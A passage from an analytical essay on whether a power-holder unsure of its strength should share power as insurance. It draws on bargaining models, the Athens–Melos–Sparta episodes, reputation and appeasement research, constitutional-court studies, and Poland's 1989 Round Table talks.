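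However, the rival's share has to be roughly as large as its real strength. A rival with a 5 percent share becomes dissatisfied once its chance of winning passes about 5.6 percent, so a settlement that gives the rival little protects only against small errors in judging its strength. Some rivals also want more than anyone will concede. Powell describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s. A few days before the war began, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

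Even a rival with a fair share may attack:

- **Striking first may help.** If war destroys a tenth of the total and attacking, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points, no division makes both sides prefer peace to a surprise attack.
- **Peace may be expensive.** Suppose a state with half of the total spends 0.2 on defence every year, which leaves it 0.3. An even chance of winning a war that destroys 30 percent of everything is worth 0.35. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to dictatorship.
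- **The people who decide may want something else.** A government may expect victory to keep it in office.

The last of these can make a settlement impossible. Suppose a country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the total. It should accept any peaceful share above 54 percent, and its rival would concede up to 64 percent. But its ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after a victory. If whoever rules gets four-fifths of the country's resources, the faction will demand about 80 percent of the total to keep the peace.

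A rival that could win permanently is especially hard to satisfy, because it would have to fight only once and would never have to worry about the actor again.

### Institutions that are costly to overturn

Joint institutions can make a breach more destructive. If two factions share courts, a tax office and an army with officers from both sides, officials may resign and soldiers may fight one another when one faction tries to seize control. In the earlier example, suppose breaking the settlement would destroy 40 percent of the total instead of 10 percent. The rival could then expect only 0.54 from a fight, and the actor could keep up to 0.46, nearly all of the half it was promised.

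The damage has to last if it is to deter a patient winner. In Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, war causes a fixed, one-time loss, which hardly matters to a patient state comparing it with an endless stream of benefits. Powell considers it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the benefits in every later period, which would matter even to a patient state. Losing an institution that the winner could rebuild in two years is closer to Fearon's one-time loss, and a party that expects to rule for centuries would hardly notice it.

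The winner may also be able to take over an institution without wrecking it. Kagan (2007), in a Yale lecture on Athens after its defeat, describes how the oligarchs known as the Thirty set up a council of 500. It was the same size as the old democratic council, but its members were extreme oligarchs, and the Thirty gave it judicial powers. A constitution that reserves seats for the weaker party offers little protection if the stronger party chooses who sits in them. Real protection requires enforcers the winner can't replace, such as a foreign army or, as some people hope, AI systems.

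### A stake in the giver's survival

The stronger party may protect the weaker actor because it needs a customer, an ally or a buffer against someone else. This works best when the weaker actor's value depends on its cooperation. A conqueror can confiscate a gold mine more easily than the skills of a hostile population.

Weaker members of the settlement also have a reason to defend the actor's share, because if the strongest party takes it, theirs may be next. They can help only if they are strong enough together and act in time. But the strongest party can offer them part of what it takes, as Russia did with Austria and Prussia in the partitions of Poland.

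All of this depends on the stronger party still having serious rivals. Once it has defeated the last one, it needs no buffers or allies, and it may not need customers for much longer.

### Gratitude and precedent

A stronger party might show restraint because it expects to need the same treatment later. Suppose it could gain 0.05 by breaking the settlement, but would then lose protection worth 0.5 if it became weak. It should keep the deal if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance of becoming weak. If it could gain 0.4, that chance would have to exceed 80 percent. A precedent of restraint can thus prevent petty violations much more easily than a complete takeover. It also works only if whoever is powerful later remembers who kept the rule and cares about it.

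This reason for restraint disappears if the stronger party faces no later round. A party with a decisive strategic advantage has almost no chance of becoming weak again, so even a tiny gain outweighs the loss of the precedent. The problem can also begin before the crisis. If everyone knows that one crisis will permanently settle who dominates, nobody expects to be rewarded for behaving well in it, so they have less reason to behave well beforehand.

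Gratitude is the only one of these mechanisms that could still work in a final round, because a grateful winner wants to repay a favour even if nobody can force it to. It is also the hardest to rely on as insurance, because it depends on the character of whoever holds power at the time, who may have forgotten the favour or never benefited from it. An actor that shares only 1 percent because it thinks it can't lose also may not seem to deserve much gratitude.

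### Melos and the surrender of Athens

In 416 BC, nine years after refusing the Spartan offer, Athens attacked Melos, a neutral island with ties to Sparta. Bosworth's *Athens and Melos* puts the island's population at not much more than three thousand, about the number of fighting men Athens sent. In Thucydides' account of the negotiations, the Melians warned the Athenians that they had as much interest as anyone in preserving the right of people in danger to appeal to fairness, because if Athens ever fell, it would be "a signal for the heaviest vengeance" and an example to the world.

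The Athenians were more worried about looking weak if they left the island alone. They replied that a defeated empire had less to fear from a rival like Sparta than from subjects who overthrew their rulers, and that they would take the risk. After a siege, the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed the men they had captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists to take over the island.

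Bosworth notes that the dialogue is clearly not a word-for-word record. Thucydides also lived to see Athens defeated, so he may have written it with that defeat in mind.

In 405 BC the Spartan commander Lysander captured the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami, in the Hellespont. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and to many other small Greek peoples. Every ally had deserted them immediately after the battle except Samos, where the common people had slaughtered the aristocrats and so probably had more to fear from a Spartan victory than others did.

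Some Athenians did suffer vengeance. When Lysander asked his allies what to do with the prisoners, they recalled that Athens had voted to cut off the right hand of every man it captured, and that an Athenian general, Philocles, had thrown the crews of two captured ships overboard. They executed all the Athenian prisoners except Adeimantus, who had opposed the decree about the hands. He is the clearest case in the story of someone protected by his earlier restraint, although Xenophon adds that some people accused him of betraying the fleet.

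The city fared better. At a congress in Sparta, the Corinthians and Thebans especially opposed any treaty and wanted to destroy Athens. Plutarch, in *Lysander* (1916 translation), reports a story that a Theban proposed razing the city and leaving the land for sheep. Sparta refused to destroy Athens but required it to demolish the Long Walls, which connected the city to its port, and the port's own walls. Athens also had to surrender all but twelve ships, take back its exiles and follow Sparta in war.

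These terms were harsher than the ones Sparta had offered some months earlier, when it asked Athens to tear down only about two kilometres of each Long Wall. The Athenians jailed a man for recommending acceptance. They went on starving, and had less to bargain with when they negotiated again.

The Spartans said they would not enslave Athens, a Greek city that had done such great service when Persia threatened Greece some 75 years before. If so, they acted out of gratitude, but for help against a common enemy rather than for generosity towards a weaker rival. Kagan dismisses the explanation with "if you can believe that, you can believe anything". He thinks Sparta feared that Thebes would occupy an empty Attica, the territory around Athens. Bosworth attributes the decision to Athens' reputation and the huge number of people involved. Plutarch also tells of a banquet where a singer performed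 a chorus by the Athenian playwright Euripides, and the victorious leaders felt it would be cruel to destroy a city that produced such poets.

Sparta's most plausible main reason for sparing Athens seems to be fear of Thebes, which had gained power during the war and later became Sparta's most dangerous enemy. If so, Sparta faced a later round in which Athens could be useful. But this protection did not depend on any generosity by Athens. A balance of power can save a weak party whether it included or excluded its rivals. It then raises d along with g, and the payout may not grow at all.

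The Melians' warning was therefore wrong about the worst outcome, at least in this case. The Athenians had guessed correctly that Sparta would treat them less harshly in defeat than their own subjects might. Exclusion may still have harmed Athens greatly. Athens lost its empire, and its allies might have been slower to desert a gentler leader, though they might equally have abandoned any leader that had just lost a fleet. Nobody can say how Sparta would have treated Athens if the Athenians had spared Melos.

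Sparta did not treat the massacre as a precedent either. Lysander expelled the Athenian colonists and restored the surviving Melians to their island. According to Bosworth, one Melian had held a command in the Spartan navy that defeated Athens, so the massacre had not made the survivors harmless.

Sparta's restraint had limits as well. Lysander put the Thirty in power, and by ancient estimates they killed about 1,500 Athenians. One of the Thirty, Theramenes, objected that a minority government should be winning supporters, and that driving people out of the city ensured it had more enemies than friends. His colleagues had him executed. Democratic exiles defeated the Thirty within months, but an amnesty protected nearly all of the oligarchs' supporters from punishment. The Spartan king Pausanias had come with an army and helped negotiate the settlement, and Kagan thinks he would have insisted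 on the amnesty.

### Sparta asks for the favour back

In 370 BC Sparta was the weak party. Thebes had crushed its army at Leuctra the year before and was now invading its territory, so Sparta sent envoys to Athens for help. Xenophon writes that the Athenians at first grumbled that Sparta had been hostile to them when it was prosperous. The argument that weighed most with them was that Sparta had once stopped Thebes from destroying Athens.

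Procles, an envoy from Phlius, one of Sparta's remaining allies, then made the insurance argument in almost its modern form. He said that people and states should do favours for others "in the days when they are strongest", so that they can count on help if they ever become powerless. He added that Athens had more to fear from those it injured than from those it helped. He also argued that Thebes would attack Athens next, that Athens would do better to fight while it still had allies, and that the whole Greek world was watching. The Athenians refused to listen to the other side and voted to help Sparta with their full force.

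Xenophon admired Sparta and disliked Thebes, so he may have made the gratitude sound warmer than it was. Athens had not been grateful in 395 BC. Nine years after Sparta spared it, Athens joined a war against Sparta alongside Thebes and Corinth, the two cities that had most wanted Athens destroyed. Gratitude swayed the vote to help Sparta in 370 BC, when helping also served Athens' interests. Even then the help achieved little. The Athenian general delayed at Corinth, and the Thebans went home largely because it was winter, their supplies were running out and many of their allies had already left with their plunder.

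## Do generous terms signal weakness and invite challenge?

An illusory advantage may survive for years if no rival tests it, and a generous offer might encourage rivals to try. The Athenians gave this reason for refusing to let Melos stay neutral. According to Thucydides, their envoys told the Melians that Melian friendship would harm Athens more than Melian hostility, because Athens's subjects would take the friendship as proof of weakness, "whereas your hatred is a proof of our power".

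The Melians asked whether Athens's subjects saw no difference between a neutral island and the colonies and defeated rebels that Athens ruled. The Athenian envoys replied that justice had little to do with it. Their subjects believed that states stayed free because they were strong, and that Athens left them alone out of fear. Melos's independence was especially awkward because the island was weak and Athens ruled the sea.

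This argument works even if Athens was strong and Melos posed no threat. If many subject cities were each considering revolt, a concession that did Athens almost no harm on Melos could do it serious harm by encouraging revolts elsewhere.

The Melians replied that Athens would face vengeance if it ever fell, and that attacking them would make enemies of all the remaining neutrals, since each would expect to be next. The Athenian envoys thought free states on the mainland would be slow to take precautions, and were more afraid that independent islanders and resentful subjects might do something reckless. Both sides expected other Greeks to draw a lesson from Melos, but they disagreed about what it would be.

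A disagreement like this can decide whether inclusion is worthwhile. The earlier actor is 80 percent sure of its strength and expects rivals to test an illusory advantage half the time. Suppose the premium for inclusion is 0.1, and the actor keeps half of the total if it includes its rivals and they expose it as weak. It can then expect 0.90 from exclusion and 0.86 from inclusion. If the Athenians are right and generous terms make a test certain, inclusion falls to 0.82. If the Melians are right and exclusion makes a test certain, exclusion falls to 0.80 and inclusion becomes the better choice.

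### What an offer gives away

How weak an offer looks depends on who else would have made it. Suppose a challenger thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an actor is weak. It gains 2 by challenging a weak actor and loses 1 by challenging a strong one. If b is the probability it gives to the actor being weak, it can expect

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

from a challenge. It therefore challenges when b is above one third, and at 10 percent it stays quiet.

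Now suppose that weak actors always offer generous terms and strong ones do so one time in five. Out of 100 actors, all 10 weak ones make the offer, and so do 18 of the 90 strong ones. An actor that makes the offer therefore has a 10 in 28 (about 36 percent) chance of being weak, so the challenger attacks.

| How often strong actors make the offer | Chance that an actor making it is weak | Expected gain from a challenge |
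|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 2 |
| One time in five | 36% | 0.07 |
| Half the time | 18% | −0.45 |
| Always | 10% | −0.7 |

If strong actors made the offer more than about 22 percent of the time, the challenger would not act. Generosity is therefore dangerous mainly where strong actors are rarely generous. If they always are, the challenger learns nothing from an offer, and a weak actor can safely make one too. The Athenians had partly created their own problem, because the more they ruled by fear, the more unusual any leniency would seem.

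The content of the offer also matters. Suppose it gives the challenger 0.3, which the challenger forfeits by attacking. If the chance that the actor is weak is 36 percent, an attack is worth only 0.07, so the challenger keeps the 0.3 and does not attack, even though the offer has made the actor look weaker. But if only weak actors made offers, the actor would have to concede 2 to prevent an attack, which is everything the challenger could win by attacking.

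Weak actors also have a reason to stop making offers that attract attacks. If they start refusing to compromise, as most strong actors do, a refusal is no longer good evidence of strength.

Actors in this model know whether they are weak, but the insurance argument is for actors that don't. An actor whose advantage is illusory still believes it is probably strong, so its offer can reveal its doubts but not its weakness. Suppose rivals infer from an offer that the actor is only 80 percent sure of its strength. If its confidence is well calibrated and they know nothing more, they should put the chance that it is weak at 20 percent, which is too low to justify a challenge. Rivals would challenge an actor that made an offer as insurance only if it put its own chance of being weak above one third, or if they had evidence that it didn't have.

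### When generosity suggests strength

Sometimes a generous actor looks stronger than a harsh one. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignalling and explain it with a job interview. Applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer. Lenient grading at school gave the middle and top groups the same good grades. The interviewer will also hear from the applicants' former bosses, who praise all the top applicants, half the middle ones and none of the bottom ones.

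Suppose the interviewer assumes that only middle applicants mention their grades. A middle applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet may be mistaken for a top applicant or a bottom one, and gets 650 on average. A top applicant can count on the boss's praise, so he gets 900 by keeping quiet and 700 by mentioning his grades. Bottom applicants would have to lie about their grades, and the risk of getting caught deters them.

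Feltovich and colleagues observe that minor officials prove their status "with petty displays of authority", while truly powerful people do it through magnanimity. Similarly, a state whose fleet everyone can see may be able to treat a small neighbour mildly, while a middling power has to make a show of force.

Generosity can signal strength only if observers also have good information from another source. If the boss misjudges a quarter of the top and bottom applicants, a top applicant gains only 12.5 by keeping quiet, compared with 200 before. An actor whose supposed advantage is a secret weapon or an untested army would struggle to impress anyone by being generous.

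Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Players learned whether their skill was high, medium or low and then chose a good or bad grade. A computer set their pay according to the grade and a test score. In half the sessions, the scores were random. In the others, high-skill players always passed and low-skill players always failed. High-skill players could therefore safely choose the bad grade, although they received a small bonus for choosing the good one.

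In the first three rounds, high-skill players chose the good grade 98 percent of the time, whether scores were random or informative. In rounds 10 to 12, they chose it 95 percent of the time when scores were random but only 56 percent of the time when scores were informative, because many had learned to hold back. However, medium-skill players also chose the good grade less often when scores were informative, which the theory doesn't predict. Because a computer played the employers, the experiment didn't test whether human observers would interpret restraint as confidence.

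Some strong actors deliberately try to look weak. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) points out that a strong actor gets better terms if its opponent recognises its strength, but can benefit from tactical surprise in a war if its opponent thinks it is weak. A cautious rival will therefore hesitate to treat mild behaviour as proof of weakness.

Even letting an attack go unpunished can be consistent with strength. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) models a challenger who can launch a small attack and then a larger one. The defender announces in advance which attacks it will punish, and incurs a loss if it breaks its word. Some challengers want only the smaller prize, so a defender that waits may never have to fight.

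If breaking its word would hurt it enough, even a weak defender will punish the larger attack. Weak and strong defenders then both let a small attack pass, and most challengers stay away because they expect punishment later. But if a weak defender would rather break its word than punish anyone, a strong one may have to punish the small attack to prove its strength. In that case, a defender that lets the small attack pass reveals that it is weak, and the larger attack follows.

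Levine and Ohanian treat the United States in the late nineteenth century as a challenger with limited aims and Vladimir Putin as one who was always going to attack again. They infer these aims from what each challenger did later, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Someone deciding how to respond to the first attack doesn't yet know what the challenger will do next.

### Reassuring rivals about the next demand

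The Melians were more concerned with what neutrals would learn about Athenian intentions from Melos's fate. A neutral has little reason to stay peaceful if it expects an attack whatever it does.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that a risky gesture can reassure a rival if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. For example, suppose that an actor loses 3 if the other side exploits its gesture. If the other side responds well, a trustworthy actor gains 5, while one that would prefer to dominate gains only 2. If both responses are equally likely, the trustworthy actor expects to gain 1 and the other expects to lose 0.5, so only the trustworthy actor will make the gesture. The gesture would reassure nobody if an actor planning a betrayal wanted the other side's trust just as much.

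*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in the laboratory and found strong support for its predictions about which way signals change behaviour.

Powerful actors especially need to reassure others. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that a target gives in to a threat only if it expects to be punished for refusing and left safe if it complies. Greater power makes an actor's threats more believable but its promises of safety less so. They cite political scientist Thomas Christensen's argument that when American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that the United States was bent on aggression and dismissed its later promises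 of restraint.

In a March 2018 survey, 1,028 Americans were asked to imagine advising their government in a crisis set in 2025, in which China demands sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

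If China had kept its agreement, respondents were about a third of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, that it would stop at these islands, and about 13 percent less willing to resist. Chinese military superiority lowered that confidence by about a fifth of a point.

Restraint towards Vietnam had no detectable effect on how believable respondents found China's threats, although the Athenians would have predicted that it would make them less believable. This is only modest evidence against the Athenian view, because the respondents were members of the public judging an imaginary crisis, and they read about China keeping a bargain rather than making a new concession.

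### Do concessions bring further demands?

*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) traces the Athenian argument through Machiavelli to American presidents since the Second World War. Machiavelli warned that those who yield to a threat face further demands and lose their supporters' respect. President Clinton made the same argument in October 1993, after eighteen American soldiers died in Somalia, when he said that unless the United States responded firmly, it would be "open season on Americans".

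In his doctoral dissertation, *Dovish Reputation Theory*, the political scientist Joshua Schwartz finds that backing down damages a state's reputation for resolve, meaning its perceived willingness to fight for what it wants. But fighting can also damage that reputation by making a country weary of war, and this harm can equal or outweigh the benefit of standing firm. His evidence comes from survey experiments with the public and members of the British Parliament, statistical analyses of election manifestos and military disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq War.

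The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) lists four conditions that Schwartz thinks make war-weariness more likely: the aim is to change a foreign regime, few direct security interests are at stake, many lives are lost and much money is spent, or the war ends in defeat. An actor that overestimates its own power is especially likely to face the last two.

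The best statistical evidence for the Athenian side comes from *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), which uses records of 2,332 military disputes, from threats to wars, between 1816 and 2001. In this study, a country gets a bad reputation if it yields in a dispute without using force. The effect of yielding fades over ten years.

A country that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years, after accounting for relative power and its number of recent disputes. Countries other than the one it had yielded to were also about 60 percent more likely to challenge it. Winning had the opposite effect. A country with no military victory in the past ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won in the previous year. A change of leader made no clear difference to a country's reputation.

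Onlookers drew fairly specific lessons. Countries that had yielded over territory were more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Disputes are rare between any two countries, so doubling the risk still leaves most pairs at peace. *Revisiting Reputation* measures capitulation rather than generosity. It counts compromises toward neither a good nor a bad reputation, because observers could interpret them either way. The data do not count a strong actor as having yielded if it offers rivals a share before anyone has threatened it.

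Some political scientists have doubted that reputations for resolve matter at all. One study found no evidence that Nazi leaders in the 1930s, or American officials in the Cold War, predicted their opponents' behaviour from past retreats. *Revisiting Reputation* replies that past behaviour has its main effect before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start one. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would always make a deal in such cases, a mistake that led to war. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) reviews newer books and describes them as a step towards agreement that reputation is important.

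### When an actor can't fight everyone

Showing resolve uses up troops and money, which makes an actor an easier target. Treisman defines appeasement as making one-sided concessions in the hope of avoiding conflict, and models a central power that faces two rivals in turn.

Suppose each of two rivals is supposed to pay the central power 15, and a fight costs the central power 10. If the central power is strong and fights the first rival for refusing, it collects 15 and is left with 5. But the fight halves what it could extract from the second rival to 7.5, less than the 10 another fight would cost. The second rival sees this and refuses too. If the central power doesn't fight the first rival, it keeps the strength to fight the second, who therefore pays, and it ends up with 15.

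This works only if the second rival thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the central power is strong. As in the earlier model, the first concession gives the rival no reason to revise that estimate, because a strong power would have conceded too. The result reverses if the central power can fight many times without exhausting itself, because it can then fight one rival to deter the others.

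Treisman's main case is Britain at the end of the nineteenth century. It gave way to the United States over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. During the same period it sent 300,000 troops to the Boer War in South Africa, and its government worried most about France and Russia. The concession over Venezuela did not embolden the French. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

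Spain did the opposite in the seventeenth century. The ministers of Philip IV believed that losing one possession would lead to the loss of the rest, and they fought almost everywhere to protect the monarchy's reputation. While Spain was intervening in Italy, its spending on the war in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. By 1640 Spain could not prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

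Treisman does not present these cases as a test, and Spain also suffered plagues, droughts and an economic depression. Still, the cases show that onlookers sometimes pay more attention to an actor's remaining forces than to its record of standing firm.

Munich is the standard counterexample, since concessions did not satisfy Hitler. But British leaders were worried about their resources. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain proposed spending less on defending the empire and more on an air force to deter Germany. In December 1937 the military chiefs warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain could defend itself against Germany, Italy and Japan at once. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* argues that appeasement can also aim only to avoid war in the short term, and disputes the traditional view that Britain was naively trying to satisfy Hitler's grievances. A state that is buying time should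 expect further demands, so they don't prove that its concessions failed.

### How the form of an offer changes its meaning

An actor that makes an offer before anyone threatens it doesn't teach its rivals that threats work. After Mytilene revolted against Athens, the speaker Diodotus told the Athenians that treating free people well beforehand prevented revolts better than punishing them severely afterwards. In Treisman's model, a central power has to ask less of the rivals that a fight would hurt least, even if it also fights someone else to prove its resolve. But the central power in that model knows how much a fight would hurt each rival. When a central power doesn't know this, rivals have a reason to act more belligerent than they are to get better terms.

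The Athenians had already landed an army on Melos when they discussed its neutrality, so sailing away would have looked like a retreat however they explained it. They could have accepted neutrality years earlier with much less risk to their reputation.

An offer is also safer if the actor keeps its defences and lets everyone see them. In the earlier example, the challenger began with a 10 percent belief that the actor was weak, and an offer raised this to 36 percent. If visible defences had lowered the initial figure to 5 percent, the same offer would have raised it only to 21 percent, too low for a challenge. Defences can also increase what the challenger loses if its attack fails. If it lost 3 instead of 1 by attacking a strong actor, it would attack only when more than 60 percent sure that the actor was weak. A concession that hands over the defences loses both benefits and gives the rival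 something it could later use as a weapon.

How the actor delivers the benefits matters just as much. The 0.3 deterred the challenger because attacking would have meant losing it. A rival that receives everything on the first day can attack and still keep it, so a yearly income or continuing access to a market gives it more reason not to attack than a single payment of the same value.

The actor should also make clear that the offer is final. If rivals think they can reopen it whenever they like, a concession gives them reason to expect that another demand would succeed. In Levine and Ohanian's model, a defender can safely let a small attack pass because it has promised to punish a larger one and would suffer heavy losses if it broke that promise. An actor might likewise grant a share and publicly stake its reputation on refusing anything more.

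The stronger side must also treat the settlement as final. Schelling, whom Cebul and colleagues quote, noted that someone who demands that an opponent move back a mile will find it hard to prove that he won't "try again for the second mile". The best proof is a long record of keeping such promises, but that record is easy to damage. Before dismantling his nuclear programme, Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances that Washington would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States took part in a military intervention against his regime, which gave other governments reason to doubt that a similar offer would be final.

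## What happened to power-holders who shared, and to those who did not?

Rulers seldom record how sure they were of their own strength, so it is hard to check whether those who shared power as insurance did better than those who refused. Constitutions offer some of the best evidence, because their writers have to choose the rules before knowing who will govern under them.

### Constitutions as political insurance

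The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that the rules in a new constitution depend on what its drafters know about their own strength. Wikisum's *Przeworski*, a set of student notes on his book, lists three cases. When everyone knows one side is stronger, the rules favour that side. When everyone knows the sides are evenly matched, they may fight a civil war or agree on a constitution that doesn't last. When nobody knows who is stronger, every side wants checks and balances, and the constitution is the most stable of the three. McFaul (2002), in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, quotes Przeworski's explanation that people who "know little about their political strength" choose the rules whose worst outcome is least bad, as Rawls thought people would behind the veil of ignorance.

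Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, turned this kind of reasoning into a prediction about courts that can strike down laws. A party that loses an election can use such a court to challenge the new government, but the court will also constrain the party if it wins. Drafters should therefore create one when

probability of losing × average cost of losing > cost of answering to judges they don't control

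This resembles the break-even formula, except that the party bears the whole premium whether it wins or loses. Ginsburg considers the premium small because a court has only a few members and costs much less to run than a second legislative chamber. He adds that a party doesn't have to be risk-averse to want a court. If it has only a one-in-four chance of governing, it will probably need the court's protection.

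He tested the prediction on eighteen countries that left communism after 1989. He estimated how confident the drafters had been from the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs, usually after the first election under the new constitution. Where the gap was wide, he expected courts with fewer judges, shorter terms and less access for ordinary citizens.

The results were in the direction he expected. Courts had about one judge fewer for every extra ten percentage points in the leading party's advantage. Judges' terms were also shorter and access to the court was narrower when the advantage was larger, but with so few countries, chance could easily explain those two results. An index combining all three features fell clearly as the advantage grew.

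Ginsburg found that the strongest parties created weaker courts, which is the opposite of what a rival theory predicts. That theory treats a strong court as a *pre-commitment*, a way for a dominant party to limit its own power so that smaller parties will trust it enough to sign. Smaller parties have more to fear from a more dominant party, so the theory predicts that the strongest parties will create the strongest courts.

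France followed the same pattern over time. Charles de Gaulle was confident of his popularity and drafted the constitution of 1958 around it. His constitutional council could review laws only before they took effect, and only when certain government bodies asked. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party governed in a coalition and could expect to lose power, let minority groups in parliament request reviews too.

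Ginsburg's statistical test is crude, though. A court with fifteen judges doesn't obviously protect losers better than one with nine, and Belarus, which had the narrowest gap, gave ordinary citizens no access to its court. He also infers the drafters' confidence from a later election result. This inference works only if they judged their own popularity fairly accurately, but the insurance argument is mainly about actors who don't.

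### Adding the cost of defeat

A party that expects to lose may still want little insurance if defeat means only a few years in opposition. A later study of 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006 therefore multiplied the chance of losing office by how bad the loss would be. It estimated the chance from the strength of opposition parties in the legislature, and the severity from the share of the country's leaders since the Second World War who had gone to prison, gone into exile or been killed after leaving office. In 1970 that share was over 60 percent in Venezuela and zero in India.

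When this combined measure rose within a country, its courts tended to be more independent, even after accounting for national income and the age of the democracy. But courts also influence how many former leaders go to prison, so the correlation alone can't show which causes which.

The researchers therefore used *instruments*, outside influences that should affect the courts only by changing the demand for insurance. Oil production helps governments stay in office, and rulers may learn what to fear from how neighbouring countries treat former leaders. The researchers multiplied these two influences together to make one instrument, then made a second with foreign aid in place of oil. Using both, they estimated that moving from the lower quartile of demand to the upper one raised judicial independence by about one standard deviation, roughly as much as the courts of several Latin American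 countries had changed over their whole democratic history.

The estimate is reliable only if the instruments are valid. Oil money may help a ruler weaken the courts directly, and donors may make aid conditional on court reform. The researchers compared the results from their two instruments, but both rely on the same figures for neighbouring countries, so the comparison could miss a flaw in those figures. They also had to assume that an independent court is an equal burden on every government, because they could not measure that burden.

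Both studies show who adopts political insurance, but not whether it protects them. Belarus adopted its court in 1994, and by the end of 1996 President Alexander Lukashenko had rewritten the constitution and greatly increased his control over the judges. The findings also suggest that the actors the insurance argument is meant for are hard to persuade. Confident parties adopt the least protection, so a party that has overestimated its strength will probably be unprotected when it discovers its mistake.

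### Does uncertainty lead to compromise or to conflict?

McFaul doubts that uncertainty makes rivals share. When he wrote, only eight of the 28 states that had abandoned communism were liberal democracies, and few of the eight had become so through a compromise between equals. In most of the eight, the democrats had been much stronger and had imposed rules that also protected the losers. Where the old rulers were much stronger, they imposed a new dictatorship. Where the two sides were about equal, the usual result was a long confrontation and an unstable regime, and in Tajikistan it was civil war.

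McFaul's explanation is that an uncertain balance of power can tempt both sides to believe they will win. He cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey's conclusion that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. The insurance argument depends on each side doubting its own strength, and in the evenly matched countries McFaul describes, neither side did so enough. The losers who did receive protection got it mostly because the winners held democratic principles.

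Corrales (2006), in *Power Asymmetries and the Origins of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from cases in Latin America and the founding of the United States. A weak opposition cannot extract concessions, so the stronger side writes a constitution with an overpowering presidency, which gives the opposition good reason to undermine the constitution. Corrales argues that constitutions are most likely to last when the incumbent is strong and the opposition is only a little weaker. If the incumbent is the weaker side, it may refuse to negotiate because it fears the new rules would hurt it.

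The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because McFaul counts a secure dictatorship as a stable outcome, while Corrales is interested in whether the opposition accepts the rules. Excluding opponents can also harm a country without harming the ruler. In Venezuela in 1999, supporters of President Hugo Chávez won more than 90 percent of the seats in the assembly that wrote a new constitution. His opponents tried to overthrow him in 2002, but he survived and governed until his death in 2013.

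### Poland's communists in 1989

Poland's communist leaders agreed to share power but badly misjudged how much of it they could keep. After two waves of strikes in 1988, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party leader, offered talks to Solidarity, the independent trade union he had suppressed under martial law in 1981. *Return to Diversity* credits him with the sense not to treat his narrow escape from the strikes as a victory. The Round Table talks opened on 6 February 1989 and ended on 5 April.

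In *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*, Hayden draws on interviews with many of the participants and concludes that most of the party's negotiators meant to stay in control and saw the deal as a breathing space before fully competitive elections in 1993. The deal made Solidarity legal again and let the opposition compete for 35 percent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, with the other 65 percent reserved for the party and its allies. It also created a powerful presidency, presumably for Jaruzelski, and a new upper house, the Senate, with 100 seats open to anyone.

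One of the hardest arguments was over whether the Sejm would need a two-thirds majority to override the Senate. Solidarity wanted that rule, and the governing coalition, with only 65 percent of the seats, would fall just short of the threshold. The party's leaders gave much less thought to the rules for electing the Senate, because they expected to do well under any rules.

Polls misled Poland's communist leaders. About 30 percent of the people approached in the late 1980s refused to take part, many of them Solidarity supporters who wanted nothing to do with communist institutions. Others didn't believe their answers were secret. But even accurate figures might not have helped. Mieczysław Rakowski, then prime minister, recalled that polls in May gave the governing coalition 14 percent and Solidarity 40 percent, and that the leadership assumed everyone else would vote for the party. According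 to Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the Politburo, one of Jaruzelski's closest associates warned at several meetings that the party should be careful not to win by too much.

The leaders chose a majority system, with two or three senators for each province and a second round if nobody won a majority in the first. Three experts objected:

- Werblan predicted a complete collapse and proposed proportional representation, which Poland had used before the war. He put his case to Rakowski in a letter on 17 March.
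- Stanisław Gebethner, a professor who worked on the electoral law at the talks, proposed electing the Senate proportionally from 13 large districts.
- Jerzy Wiatr, another professor on the government side, suggested giving each voter only one vote, so that the party could hope to take second place in provinces with two seats.

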